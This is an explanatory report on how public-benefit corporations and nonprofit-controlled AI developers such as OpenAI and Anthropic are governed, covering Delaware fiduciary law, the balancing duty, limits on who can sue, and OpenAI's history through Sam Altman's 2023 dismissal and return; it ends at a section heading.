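# Public-benefit corporations and nonprofit-controlled AI companies: how they are governed and what they must disclose

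## Companies, charities and the people who can hold directors to account

A public-benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose founding document names a public benefit that the directors must balance against the stockholders' financial interests. A nonprofit-controlled company is one where a nonprofit can appoint and remove the directors, whatever its share of the profits. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, fits both descriptions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a PBC in which a trust chooses most of the directors. Both companies adopted these forms so that profit would not decide everything, but they also raise money from investors who expect a profit.

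Holding directors to account involves four separate questions: what they may consider when they make a decision, who appoints them, who can sue them, and who can see what they did. A company can change its answer to one without changing the others. For example, its directors might gain permission to put safety ahead of profit while investors keep the power to replace any director who does so. Lawyers worked out answers to all four long ago for ordinary business companies and for charities, and the AI companies have based their own arrangements largely on those answers.

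### The ordinary company

Founders create a corporation by filing a charter with a state. In Delaware, where most big American companies incorporate, the charter is formally called the certificate of incorporation. It sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes that go with each class. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or oversees the officers who do, such as the chief executive, unless the charter provides otherwise. The board generally hires and fires the officers. Stockholders do not run the business, but they elect the directors and vote on some major transactions. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director without giving a reason, although a company whose directors serve staggered terms can require one.

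A charter can also give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Voting power doesn't have to be proportional to ownership. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the Delaware judge Laster (2024) described Meta's two classes of shares. The public buys shares with one vote each, while insiders hold shares with ten. Mark Zuckerberg, a founder of Meta, owned 13.6% of the equity and still had majority control. OpenAI and Anthropic also use special classes of stock, but a nonprofit holds OpenAI's and a trust holds Anthropic's.

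Directors owe fiduciary duties no matter who appoints them. These are legal duties to act carefully and loyally for the people or purpose they serve. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its company law, divides them into care and loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to obtain the important information and read it critically before deciding. Courts find a breach only if directors were grossly negligent, meaning that they departed drastically from what a careful person would do. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, take no private advantage of their position, and not break the law to make money. A charter can excuse directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, but not the duty of loyalty.

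Under the business judgment rule, courts also will not overturn a decision by directors, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and they acted in good faith and with due care. If most of them had a conflict, they generally have to prove that the transaction was entirely fair to the company.

### Why directors must in the end serve stockholders

How much may the directors of an ordinary company do for anyone else? Quite a lot, provided that stockholders eventually gain from it.

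The condition goes back to the takeover fights of the 1980s. In *Unocal* (1985), as Laster recounts, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a board facing a hostile bid to consider the effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the wider community. Eight months later, in *Revlon*, the court set a limit. It held that the directors of Revlon, a cosmetics company, had breached their duty of loyalty when they were selling the company and favoured a bidder who had promised to support the market value of notes the company had issued. A board may look after other groups if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". Once the board is auctioning the company, there is no future business for those groups to help, and the directors' job is to get the best price.

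A later case, *eBay v. Newmark*, decided by a Delaware court in 2010, is closer to the situation of a company with a mission. Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, gives most of its services away. The two men who controlled it wanted it to stay that way after their deaths, so they adopted a "poison pill", a device that makes it prohibitively expensive for an outsider to build up a large stake. They aimed it at eBay, which already owned a minority of the shares. The judge expressed admiration for their wish to serve communities but ruled against them because they had chosen a for-profit form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay. Directors of such a company, the judge wrote, must promote its value for the benefit of its stockholders.

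The ruling is narrower than the quotation suggests. The judge also found that the two men had adopted the pill partly to punish eBay for competing with them, and that they had not seriously tried to connect craigslist's culture with profit. The judge accepted that courts will not question a rational belief that higher wages or a charitable gift ultimately helps stockholders. A board that wants to spend money on safety can usually give such a reason, since accidents and scandals are bad for business. The spending is harder to defend when directors cannot honestly say that stockholders will ever get the money back.

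*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* tested whether a wider view of stockholders' interests could close that gap. A Meta stockholder argued that sensible investors hold shares across the whole market, so directors who serve them should avoid harming the wider economy. The complaint's examples of harm included Meta's own finding that heavier use of Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. Laster dismissed the suit because directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company, regardless of what else they own.

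Laster acknowledged that this leaves the problem of externalities, which are costs that a business imposes on other people and does not pay itself. A factory that switches to a cheaper, dirtier process keeps all of the savings, while its neighbours breathe most of the smoke. Legislators can respond with regulation or a tax, but Laster pointed out that Delaware also lets a company's founders reshape directors' duties in the charter. The PBC is a ready-made form for doing so.

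### Who can sue, and who can look

A duty has little effect unless someone has standing to enforce it, meaning the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. According to Laster, only someone the director serves, or someone able to bring the claim on that person's behalf, can sue for breach of fiduciary duty. In an ordinary company, this means the stockholders. A teenager harmed by Instagram might have a different legal claim against Meta, but could not sue for breach of fiduciary duty, because Meta's directors do not owe that duty to teenagers.

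Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law also gives stockholders a right to inspect company records. Customers, employees and the general public do not have this right. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, stockholders must follow the statutory procedure strictly, and the state amended the section in March 2025 in response to concern that inspections had become too burdensome for companies.

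### The charity

A nonprofit can make a great deal of money, but it cannot distribute the surplus to the people who control it, though it can pay them reasonably for their work. Scholars call this the non-distribution constraint. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), Eldar and Ørberg treat it as a commitment device, because managers who cannot hand out the profits have bound themselves to spend them on the nonprofit's purpose.

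The commitment is hard to undo. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* describes a charity's assets as irrevocably dedicated to charitable purposes. Directors who tire of the project can dissolve the organisation, but they must pass what it owns to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. A California charity also needs the attorney general's written consent before it can convert into a for-profit corporation. (Confusingly, the California term for the commonest kind of charity is "public benefit corporation". OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are PBCs in the Delaware sense, which is to say for-profit companies with stockholders.)

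A founder creates a nonprofit under state law and then applies separately to the IRS, the federal tax agency, for tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. An exempt charity generally pays no income tax on money it earns through its charitable work, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts. In return, it accepts federal restrictions and filing duties. A charity that never obtains the exemption must still use its assets for its purpose.

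A private foundation is, roughly, a tax-exempt nonprofit that gets most of its money from one donor or a small group. If it holds more than 20% of a business and does not sell the excess in time, it faces a federal tax of up to 200%. Eldar and Ørberg point out that other exempt nonprofits, such as public charities, face few limits on owning or controlling a company. Whether a nonprofit can keep a large business may therefore depend on its tax category.

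A company's stockholders can elect directors, put forward proposals and inspect the books. A nonprofit has no stockholders, which Hwang and Lund, in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, call an enduring puzzle of the form. This leaves open who makes sure that a charity's directors stick to its purpose. In many nonprofits, the sitting directors choose their own successors. The beneficiaries can rarely step in, since there may be millions of them and no one can say exactly who they are. OpenAI's nonprofit is an extreme case, because its mission is to benefit all of humanity.

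American law gives state attorneys general the job of holding charities' directors to account. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone alive. California's *Government Code section 12598* gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and for protecting charities' assets. According to the California Department of Justice, its staff can demand documents, subpoena third parties and interview directors. The attorney general can then go to court to recover money, remove directors or dissolve the charity.

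The weakness of charity oversight is that it depends so much on one public office, the state attorney general's. Stockholders have their own money at stake and can bring a case without an official's permission. A member of the public who suspects a charity of misconduct can file a complaint but cannot make the attorney general act on it. In California, the office oversees some 135,000 registered charities. An audit there can take from six months to a few years, and the findings stay confidential unless the state brings a formal enforcement action. A spokesperson for Delaware's attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*) that the state does not often intervene at the level of a corporate charter, and that when it does, the matter usually concerns a nonprofit hospital.

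### Why AI developers wanted something in between

Neither an ordinary company nor a charity suited a laboratory that needed billions of dollars and claimed to distrust what seeking profit might do to it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which can accept gifts and borrow but cannot sell investors a share of its profits. OpenAI later explained that building artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people) would take "far more resources than we'd initially imagined". The Philadelphia Inquirer put Microsoft's investment alone at $11.6 billion by late 2025.

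Anthropic's founders set up a company rather than a charity. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, report that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, perhaps soon, and saw that the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies did not yet restrain AI developers. They wanted the company's legal structure to commit it to safety. They also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales, which explains why they chose a company. That belief was also convenient for a company seeking investors, and the three lawyers helped design the structure they describe.

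Public-benefit corporations and nonprofit control are useful only when safety and profit conflict, as when a board has to decide whether to hold back a dangerous model that would sell. If the two always went together, an ordinary Delaware company would be enough, because the business judgment rule would protect every cautious decision.

A nonprofit parent does not guarantee that the business will be run with such cases in mind. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish nonprofits that control a company for its income, such as the foundations behind Rolex and Novo Nordisk, from those that do so to make the business itself serve a social purpose. A foundation that wants income to give away has good reason to let its company maximise profit. The AI developers base their claim to be different on the social purpose of the business itself.

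OpenAI has had its present form since October 2025, when it converted its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group, a public-benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit (Fortune, 2025). *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes who appoints the directors at OpenAI and Anthropic as of November 2026. Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger for-profit companies.

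| Developer | Legal form, December 2026 | Who appoints the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC (OpenAI Group) under nonprofit control | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them |
| Anthropic | PBC with publicly traded shares | A trust appoints four of seven; the founders control the vote on the other three |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation | Alphabet's stockholders elect Alphabet's board |
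| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit corporation | SpaceX's stockholders elect SpaceX's board |

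## The public-benefit corporation: what directors must balance and who can sue

Delaware introduced the public-benefit corporation in 2013, three years after the ruling in *eBay v. Newmark*. Other states already had similar laws. B Lab, the nonprofit that also certifies companies as B Corps, had drafted a model law and urged legislatures to adopt it, and Maryland did so in 2010. *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Solomon, 2021) reports that 38 states had some such law. Most call the company a "benefit corporation", and many require it to pursue a general benefit to society and the environment, whereas Delaware requires the founders to pick a specific one. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware's version binds their directors.

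### The balancing duty

The rules for PBCs are in sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. A PBC otherwise follows the same law as any other Delaware corporation. Its charter must state in the heading that the company is a PBC and must name at least one specific public benefit. That benefit can be almost any good effect on people, communities or interests, as long as it isn't simply a return to stockholders. The statute's examples include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects, and reducing a harm also counts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

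Section 365(a) requires the board to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. The statute does not rank these interests or provide a method for weighing them, so a board could comply while giving safety most of the weight one year and very little the next.

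Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit, even to the people it is supposed to help. Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but someone who owns no Anthropic stock cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit.

Stockholders can sue, but the same subsection protects directors from them. A balancing decision satisfies a director's fiduciary duties if the director is informed and disinterested (free of conflicts of interest) and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is easy to meet, because it requires only that some sensible person might have made the same choice.

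Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director "interested" unless it would do so in an ordinary company. Executives who sit on an AI company's board and hold very valuable shares can therefore vote to release a model that will raise the value of those shares and still count as disinterested.

### The 2020 amendments

The rule about directors' shares dates from July 2020, when Delaware also made the form easier to enter and to leave. Becoming a PBC, or turning back into an ordinary company, had required two-thirds of the stockholder vote. Delaware General Assembly's *HB 341* (2020) cut both thresholds to a majority. Stockholders who want to stop a company from abandoning its public benefit now need half the votes, rather than just over a third, unless the company's charter requires more than a majority for the change. One AI company, xAI, has already dropped the form, though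 it used Nevada's version.

The act also abolished appraisal rights for stockholders who opposed an ordinary company's conversion to a public-benefit corporation. Those rights could make a conversion expensive, because they let dissenters have a court set a fair value for their shares and make the company pay it in cash. If directors without a conflict of interest fail to balance the required interests, a court no longer treats the failure as bad faith when deciding whether the charter excuses them from damages, unless the charter provides otherwise. The legislature further protected directors by clarifying that the minimum stake for suing over the balancing duty applies to every type of lawsuit.

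The history notes in the Delaware Code list no change to the eight sections since then. Elsewhere in Delaware's company law, however, an amended section 144 has, since 2025, generally protected transactions that disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence, at both PBCs and ordinary companies (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

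### The first court ruling

A Delaware court first ruled directly on PBC directors' duties on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. According to the law firm Cooley, in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), MPower's debt agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on 31 January 2025, and its attempt to raise money from investors had failed. Two funds that held about $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its stock offered to lend it about $28 million more in return for the right to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had valued the shares at $15.50 in 2021.

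If the funds converted, their stake would rise to nearly 85%, and the other stockholders' would shrink from 74.5% to about 15%. The funds could also choose a majority of the board. A committee of three directors with no interest in the deal hired advisers, looked for a less painful offer and approved this one. Those other stockholders got no vote, and some of them sued the committee, arguing that it had not searched hard enough for an alternative.

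In an ordinary company, the *Revlon* duty to get the best price would have supported that argument, because both sides accepted that the financing was a change of control. The judge, Nathan Cook, held that this duty cannot bind PBC directors, because they cannot balance three interests if they must maximise one. The law firm Sidley, in *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), distinguishes what directors must do from how closely a court should review whether they did it. Cook settled only the first question. A court might still examine whether a PBC board selling control struck a balance within a "range of reasonableness", which would be a stricter test than the business judgment rule.

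Cook didn't need to rule on that check because the suit failed under section 365(b). The stockholders conceded that the three directors were disinterested. Cook reasoned that a plaintiff who claims directors were uninformed must allege that they failed to inform themselves about all three interests, and this complaint was only about price. The stockholders did argue that the directors had done no balancing, but they raised this late and offered no facts to support it. Cook equated a judgment that "no person" would approve with waste, meaning that the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up. The deal wasn't waste because MPower got cash it badly needed.

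The ruling is ambiguous about "all three". Read literally, it would protect a board that studied the price carefully but never considered students, because the board had informed itself about one of the three interests. Cooley reads the case more cautiously and warns that a board is exposed if its records cover only the financial side. That seems the better reading of a statute that requires balancing, but another court will have to confirm it.

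Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that informed, disinterested boards with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. Their firm, Wilson Sonsini, advised Anthropic on its listing, though other firms read the case in much the same way. The case is a single decision by a trial court, which dismissed the suit before anyone had to produce evidence or show that the directors had thought about the students. As Cooley observes, MPower won because the plaintiffs never properly alleged a failure to balance.

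### Twitter, craigslist and the right to refuse a buyer

Lawyers had been asking how *Revlon* would apply to public-benefit corporations (PBCs) since the form was new. *M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute* (2014) examined whether directors' *Revlon* duty to seek the best price for stockholders would be less strict when a PBC was for sale, and whether anyone could make the buyer keep pursuing the public benefit afterwards.

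In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to illustrate the limits on an ordinary board. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk "the wrong guy to police the public square", Gadinis said, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because the offer was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's worth. An ordinary board can reject a bid it honestly considers too low, but it risks breaching its duties if the price is excellent and its real objection is the effect on users.

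If Twitter had been a PBC whose charter named a public benefit such as healthy public debate, its directors could have rejected Musk's offer on that ground. They could also have accepted it, as long as they first weighed interests other than the stockholders' financial ones.

The two men who controlled craigslist wanted to protect something similar, and they lost to eBay because they could not connect the site's culture to stockholders' profit. If they had been directors of a PBC with a suitable charter, they would not have needed that connection. They might still have lost, though, because they were acting partly out of a quarrel, and directors who do that will struggle to show that they were balancing competing interests.

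Unlike Twitter's directors, Craigslist's controllers held most of the votes, so nobody could remove them. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have refused Musk's offer, but the refusal would have cost stockholders a great deal of money, and they could have elected a new board. Under the 2020 rules, that board and a bare majority of the votes could then have ended the company's PBC status. A buyer who acquires most of the votes can normally replace the board and end PBC status in the same way.

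### Release now or wait six months

Most safety decisions don't involve selling the company. Suppose an AI company has a new model ready. Its testers worry that the model could help criminals break into hospitals' computer systems, and they want six more months to fix it. Waiting will cost the company $2 billion in profit.

An ordinary board can often justify the wait. Suppose the directors believe that releasing now carries a 5% chance of a disaster that does $50 billion of damage, and that a delay costing $2 billion would remove the risk. If the company would have to pay for all of the damage, waiting saves its stockholders an expected $2.5 billion (5% of $50 billion), which is more than the delay costs. If the company would pay for only $10 billion, and hospitals and patients would bear the rest, waiting saves stockholders an expected $0.5 billion. Ordinary directors who believed these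 numbers could not honestly claim that the delay was good for stockholders. PBC directors could count the other $40 billion, because it falls on people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

They would not have to choose to wait, however. A PBC board might conclude that the risk is small, that hospitals could use the model to find their own weaknesses, and that the $2 billion would pay for research. It could then release the model immediately, since section 365 permits either choice. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the PBC form gives the company's board "legal latitude" to weigh the wider effects of, for example, deploying an AI system.

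A stockholder who objected would have to prove that the directors failed at least one of the statute's tests. The examples here are hypothetical.

| What the stockholder must prove | In a suit over the delay | In a suit over the release |
|---|---|---|
| The directors had a conflict of interest | They own a large stake in a rival that gains from the delay | They collect a private payment if the model launches on time |
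| The directors were uninformed | They never asked what waiting would cost or achieve | They never looked at the testers' findings |
| No person of sound judgment would approve | The company got essentially nothing for its $2 billion | The company got essentially nothing from the launch |

The claim in the last row has almost no chance for either plaintiff, because six months of safety work and the revenue from a new product both have some value. The claim in the middle row is more promising, but the stockholder would probably have to show gross negligence. After *Drakes Landing*, showing that the board botched the financial estimates would not be enough. Minutes recording that the directors discussed the stockholders, the hospitals and the charter's purpose would make the suit very hard to win.

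Winning might not achieve much either. Charters customarily excuse directors from damages for carelessness, and after 2020 a failure to balance, without a conflict, gets the same treatment. The stockholder could still ask a court to order the company to stop the release or end the delay. (OpenAI accepted a stricter rule for its safety decisions as part of its restructuring.)

### Who owns enough stock to sue

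In an ordinary Delaware company, a holder of one share can sue the directors for breach of duty. Under Section 367, plaintiffs suing to enforce the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs must own at least the lesser of 2% or shares worth $2 million.

Anthropic's listing shows how much easier the $2 million threshold for listed companies makes it to sue. In May 2026, when the company was still private, investors valued it at $965 billion. Two per cent of that is about $19.3 billion, so only very large investors, or a group of large ones, could have sued. Anthropic (2026) announced that its stock had begun trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering at $83 a share. At that price, a $2 million stake is 24,097 shares, about one in every 47,000 of those sold in the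 offering. A group of 241 people with 100 shares each, worth $8,300 a person, would hold enough to sue.

The number of shares needed to sue depends on the share price, because the statute uses the market value on the day the suit is filed. At $100 a share, 20,000 shares would be enough. The threshold is based on shares rather than votes, so the nonvoting Class N stock that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other business partners bought alongside the offering appears to count.

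OpenAI Group's stock is not listed, so the full 2% threshold applies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported a value of around $500 billion for the company in late 2025, which would make a 2% stake worth about $10 billion. Microsoft easily meets the threshold with around 27%, but $2 million would not buy a critic of OpenAI enough stock to do so.

The listing therefore let a pension fund or a well-financed campaign group use a right that almost nobody could use before. Someone suing on the company's behalf must still generally have owned stock when the directors made the decision, and not have bought it afterwards to challenge them. Cook noted twice in *Drakes Landing* that the plaintiffs had not asked for the company's records before suing. Section 367 does not restrict such requests, so smaller stockholders can make them too, under the usual rules.

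More lawsuits might not mean more attention to safety. The balancing duty covers stockholders' finances as well as everyone else's interests, so a stockholder could try to enforce it over a delayed release or a reckless one. A stockholder who loses money because of a six-month delay has a financial reason to sue, whereas one who thinks the company released a model recklessly would be paying lawyers mostly for other people's benefit.

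### Does the form change anything?

Fisch and Solomon think that public-benefit corporation (PBC) status changes very little in a listed company. Stockholders still elect the board, and if they dislike its choices they can still sell their shares and drive down the price. A PBC's commitment to its public benefit is therefore only as strong as its stockholders' willingness to give up profit. Lawsuits can't make up for a lack of that willingness, because the restrictions on suing are tighter than in an ordinary company. Fisch and Solomon also read the charters of the most economically significant PBCs and found most of the stated purposes too vague to have legal force or to help an outsider judge the company. They propose specific purposes that can be assessed, and real limits on converting back to an ordinary company.

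Anthropic's purpose is somewhat vague in the same way. A board could describe almost any product launch as "responsible", and two people who both want AI to benefit humanity in the long term can disagree about whether to build it quickly.

Fisch and Solomon illustrate stockholder pressure with Etsy, an online marketplace that went public as a certified B Corp and intended to become a PBC. When it missed its earnings targets, activist investors forced it to give up both the certification and the plan to become a PBC. This is good evidence that investors can override a company's mission, but weaker evidence about the PBC form, since Etsy never adopted it.

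How much the PBC form adds depends partly on how restricted ordinary directors already are. Yosifon (2026), in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, treats it as settled law that ordinary directors may not sacrifice profit to any other goal. *Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026) finds the historical evidence for this rule overwhelming but acknowledges that some scholars disagree. If those scholars were right, a company would gain little from becoming a PBC. Many states also have laws that let ordinary directors consider employees, customers and communities, although Cooley notes that these laws tend to permit this rather than require it. In Delaware, the difference shows up in cases like the second version of the hospital example.

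Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote in 2014 that the business judgment rule would protect directors who balance interests in good faith, and Greco and Guarnera cite that passage to support their reading of section 365(b). In 2020 Strine and the law professor Dorothy Lund suggested that governments could require large companies to become PBCs in return for bailouts. But Strine also argued in 2017 that companies put stockholders first because stockholders hold the power, and Fisch and Solomon cite that article to support their side. Both sides accept that a PBC board may put something ahead of profit, but they disagree about how often a board elected by stockholders will do so.

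*The Future or Fancy?*, by the law professor Michael Dorff with Hicks and Solomon, found that venture capitalists increasingly accept PBCs as investments that can earn a reasonable return, though PBC status may be a secondary factor in their decisions. The paper describes the form as in its infancy and "not a failure". Solomon also wrote the sceptical chapter with Fisch. *A Strong First Step* (2026), which draws on Dorff's work, makes a case for the form that doesn't depend on courts. It argues that companies that take their reporting duties seriously get a regular occasion to review their decisions, and that the commitment helps to build a culture. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell whether the form builds such a culture or companies that already have one choose the form.

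Listed companies offer the best chance of settling the matter, and their number has grown. Fisch and Solomon counted four in 2021. One was Lemonade, an insurer that went public as a PBC in 2020 and whose shares rose 139% on the first day. Another was Veeva Systems, a software company that listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and converted in 2021. Warby Parker, which sells glasses, is a more recent addition. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* puts the 2026 total at nearly two dozen, including companies about to list. These companies show that investors will buy shares in a PBC and that an established public company can become one, but not that their boards have made choices an ordinary board would have rejected.

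*Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) is the most systematic attempt to find a difference between PBCs and ordinary companies. Dammann collected the charters of all 19 PBCs that had been publicly traded by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies created to merge with other businesses, and matched each with 20 ordinary Delaware companies of similar size and time on the market. The PBCs' environmental, social and governance ratings did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary companies. These ratings are a rough measure of how a company behaves, and with only 19 PBCs the study could have missed a modest difference, but a large one would probably have shown up.

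Only four of the 19 companies had charters that required more than a simple majority to end PBC status or change the public benefit. Of the other 15, 13 required a larger majority to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause but didn't use it to protect the mission. Nine companies had two classes of shares, which can protect a mission by keeping the founders in control, as long as the founders care about it. Dammann also found stronger commitments where the law firms had more experience with PBCs, and argued that lawmakers should see which arrangements work before tightening the rules.

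None of these companies had faced choices as large as those a leading AI developer faces. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the test would come if the public benefit became costly. In explaining its trust, Anthropic wrote that PBC status was important but not enough for the problems it expected from very powerful AI, because that status lets directors consider the public without making them answer to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by changing who chooses the directors.

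## Nonprofit control: OpenAI from 2015 to the 2025 restructuring

Strictly speaking, nonprofit control is a nonprofit's legal power to appoint and remove a company's directors. People also use the phrase loosely to mean that the nonprofit owns most of the profits, or that it could use its legal power without ruining the company.

A nonprofit can have legal control of a company, practical control or full ownership without having the others. It might sell investors the right to most of the profits and still appoint the chief executive. Or it might keep the profits and the right to dismiss the chief executive, but be unable to use that right because the staff would follow the chief executive to a competitor. OpenAI's nonprofit began with all three. It gave up much of the ownership in 2019, found in 2023 that its practical control was weak, and came close to giving up legal control in 2025.

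### The nonprofit laboratory

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. Musk later sued over what became of it, and FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 court ruling, sets out the facts neither side disputed. The founders wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). They agreed that a foundation would own the technology and that the organisation would not exist for anyone's private gain. It would also try to open-source its work (publish it for anyone to use).

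The nonprofit employed the researchers directly and owned what they invented, but it relied on donors. Musk gave about $38 million, including quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and its office rent until 2020.

In 2017 the founders came to fear that AGI would cost more than donors would give. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, illustrates how fast costs rose: GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in 2018. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favour adding a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". They agreed on neither, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

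### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit limited partnership. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business and limited partners supply money without running it. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the general partner, so the nonprofit's board governed the company. Investors and employees received a share of the profits but had no say in who sat on the board.

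The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit received in return a capped stake equal to the fair market value of what it had handed over, as determined by an independent valuer. It also received the right to any profits left after everyone else had reached their caps.

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million, for example, could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

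Later investors had lower multiples. The January 2026 ruling gives the terms for Microsoft, the largest of them.

| Investment | Amount put in | Most the investor could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round investor, 2019 (example) | $10 million | $1 billion | 100 |
| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| Microsoft, March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

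Microsoft could therefore receive $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, before any increase in the cap. If the $60 billion cap rose 20% a year, it would double in less than four years, and an investor may never reach a cap that rises that quickly.

An OpenAI witness put the cap for the whole partnership "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would get none of the residual until the company had earned more than that. The nonprofit had in effect bet that AGI would transform the economy, because the residual would be worth nothing if OpenAI earned $200 billion over its lifetime, a great success by ordinary standards. If OpenAI earned $3 trillion, the nonprofit could get up to about $2.75 trillion.

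OpenAI told investors that its duty to its mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit. Under the rules it announced in 2019, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The nonprofit thus had as much legal control as in 2015 but less practical control, because employees now had a financial interest in the company's growth and Microsoft had become its exclusive supplier of computing power. Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives in October 2020 contain the phrase "we are effectively owning", which the judge presumed to refer to OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers insist that Microsoft never controlled it, and they are right about legal control. Microsoft never had a vote on the nonprofit's board, although it had an observer there for less than a year,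 until July 2024.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's other four directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They did not need permission from Microsoft or any other investor. They said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave no example.

Investors and employees could not outvote the board, but employees could quit. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. If the directors had refused, they might have kept legal control of the company and its valuable software but lost most of the people who worked on it. After four days, they agreed to Altman's return, and most of them, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley,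 left the board.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not a full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. Outsiders cannot check how the investigators reached these conclusions. OpenAI could not use the conclusions at Musk's trial. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let witnesses mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently, because she did not want a separate "mini-trial" about the investigation.

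People have drawn different lessons from those four days. Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in May 2024 that a company's own governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments should regulate AI. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations later claimed that employees had backed Altman to protect the value of their stakes. OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was "zero support" for this "outrageous claim" and that the employees were dedicated to the mission. An employee could have had both motives, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

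OpenAI said the nonprofit "emerged stronger than ever". Within months it had added five independent directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. Those changes might help a future board learn about a problem earlier, but they would not stop staff from leaving if they disliked the board's response.

Another explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They gave the staff almost no reason for it and had no settled successor, so the company went through two interim chief executives in a few days. A board that could show its employees evidence of a dangerous model might keep many of them on its side, and the crisis doesn't rule that out, because the dispute was about trust in one person. But the crisis is strong evidence that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive is not enough when the staff prefer the chief executive to the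 board and a rich company is ready to hire them.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

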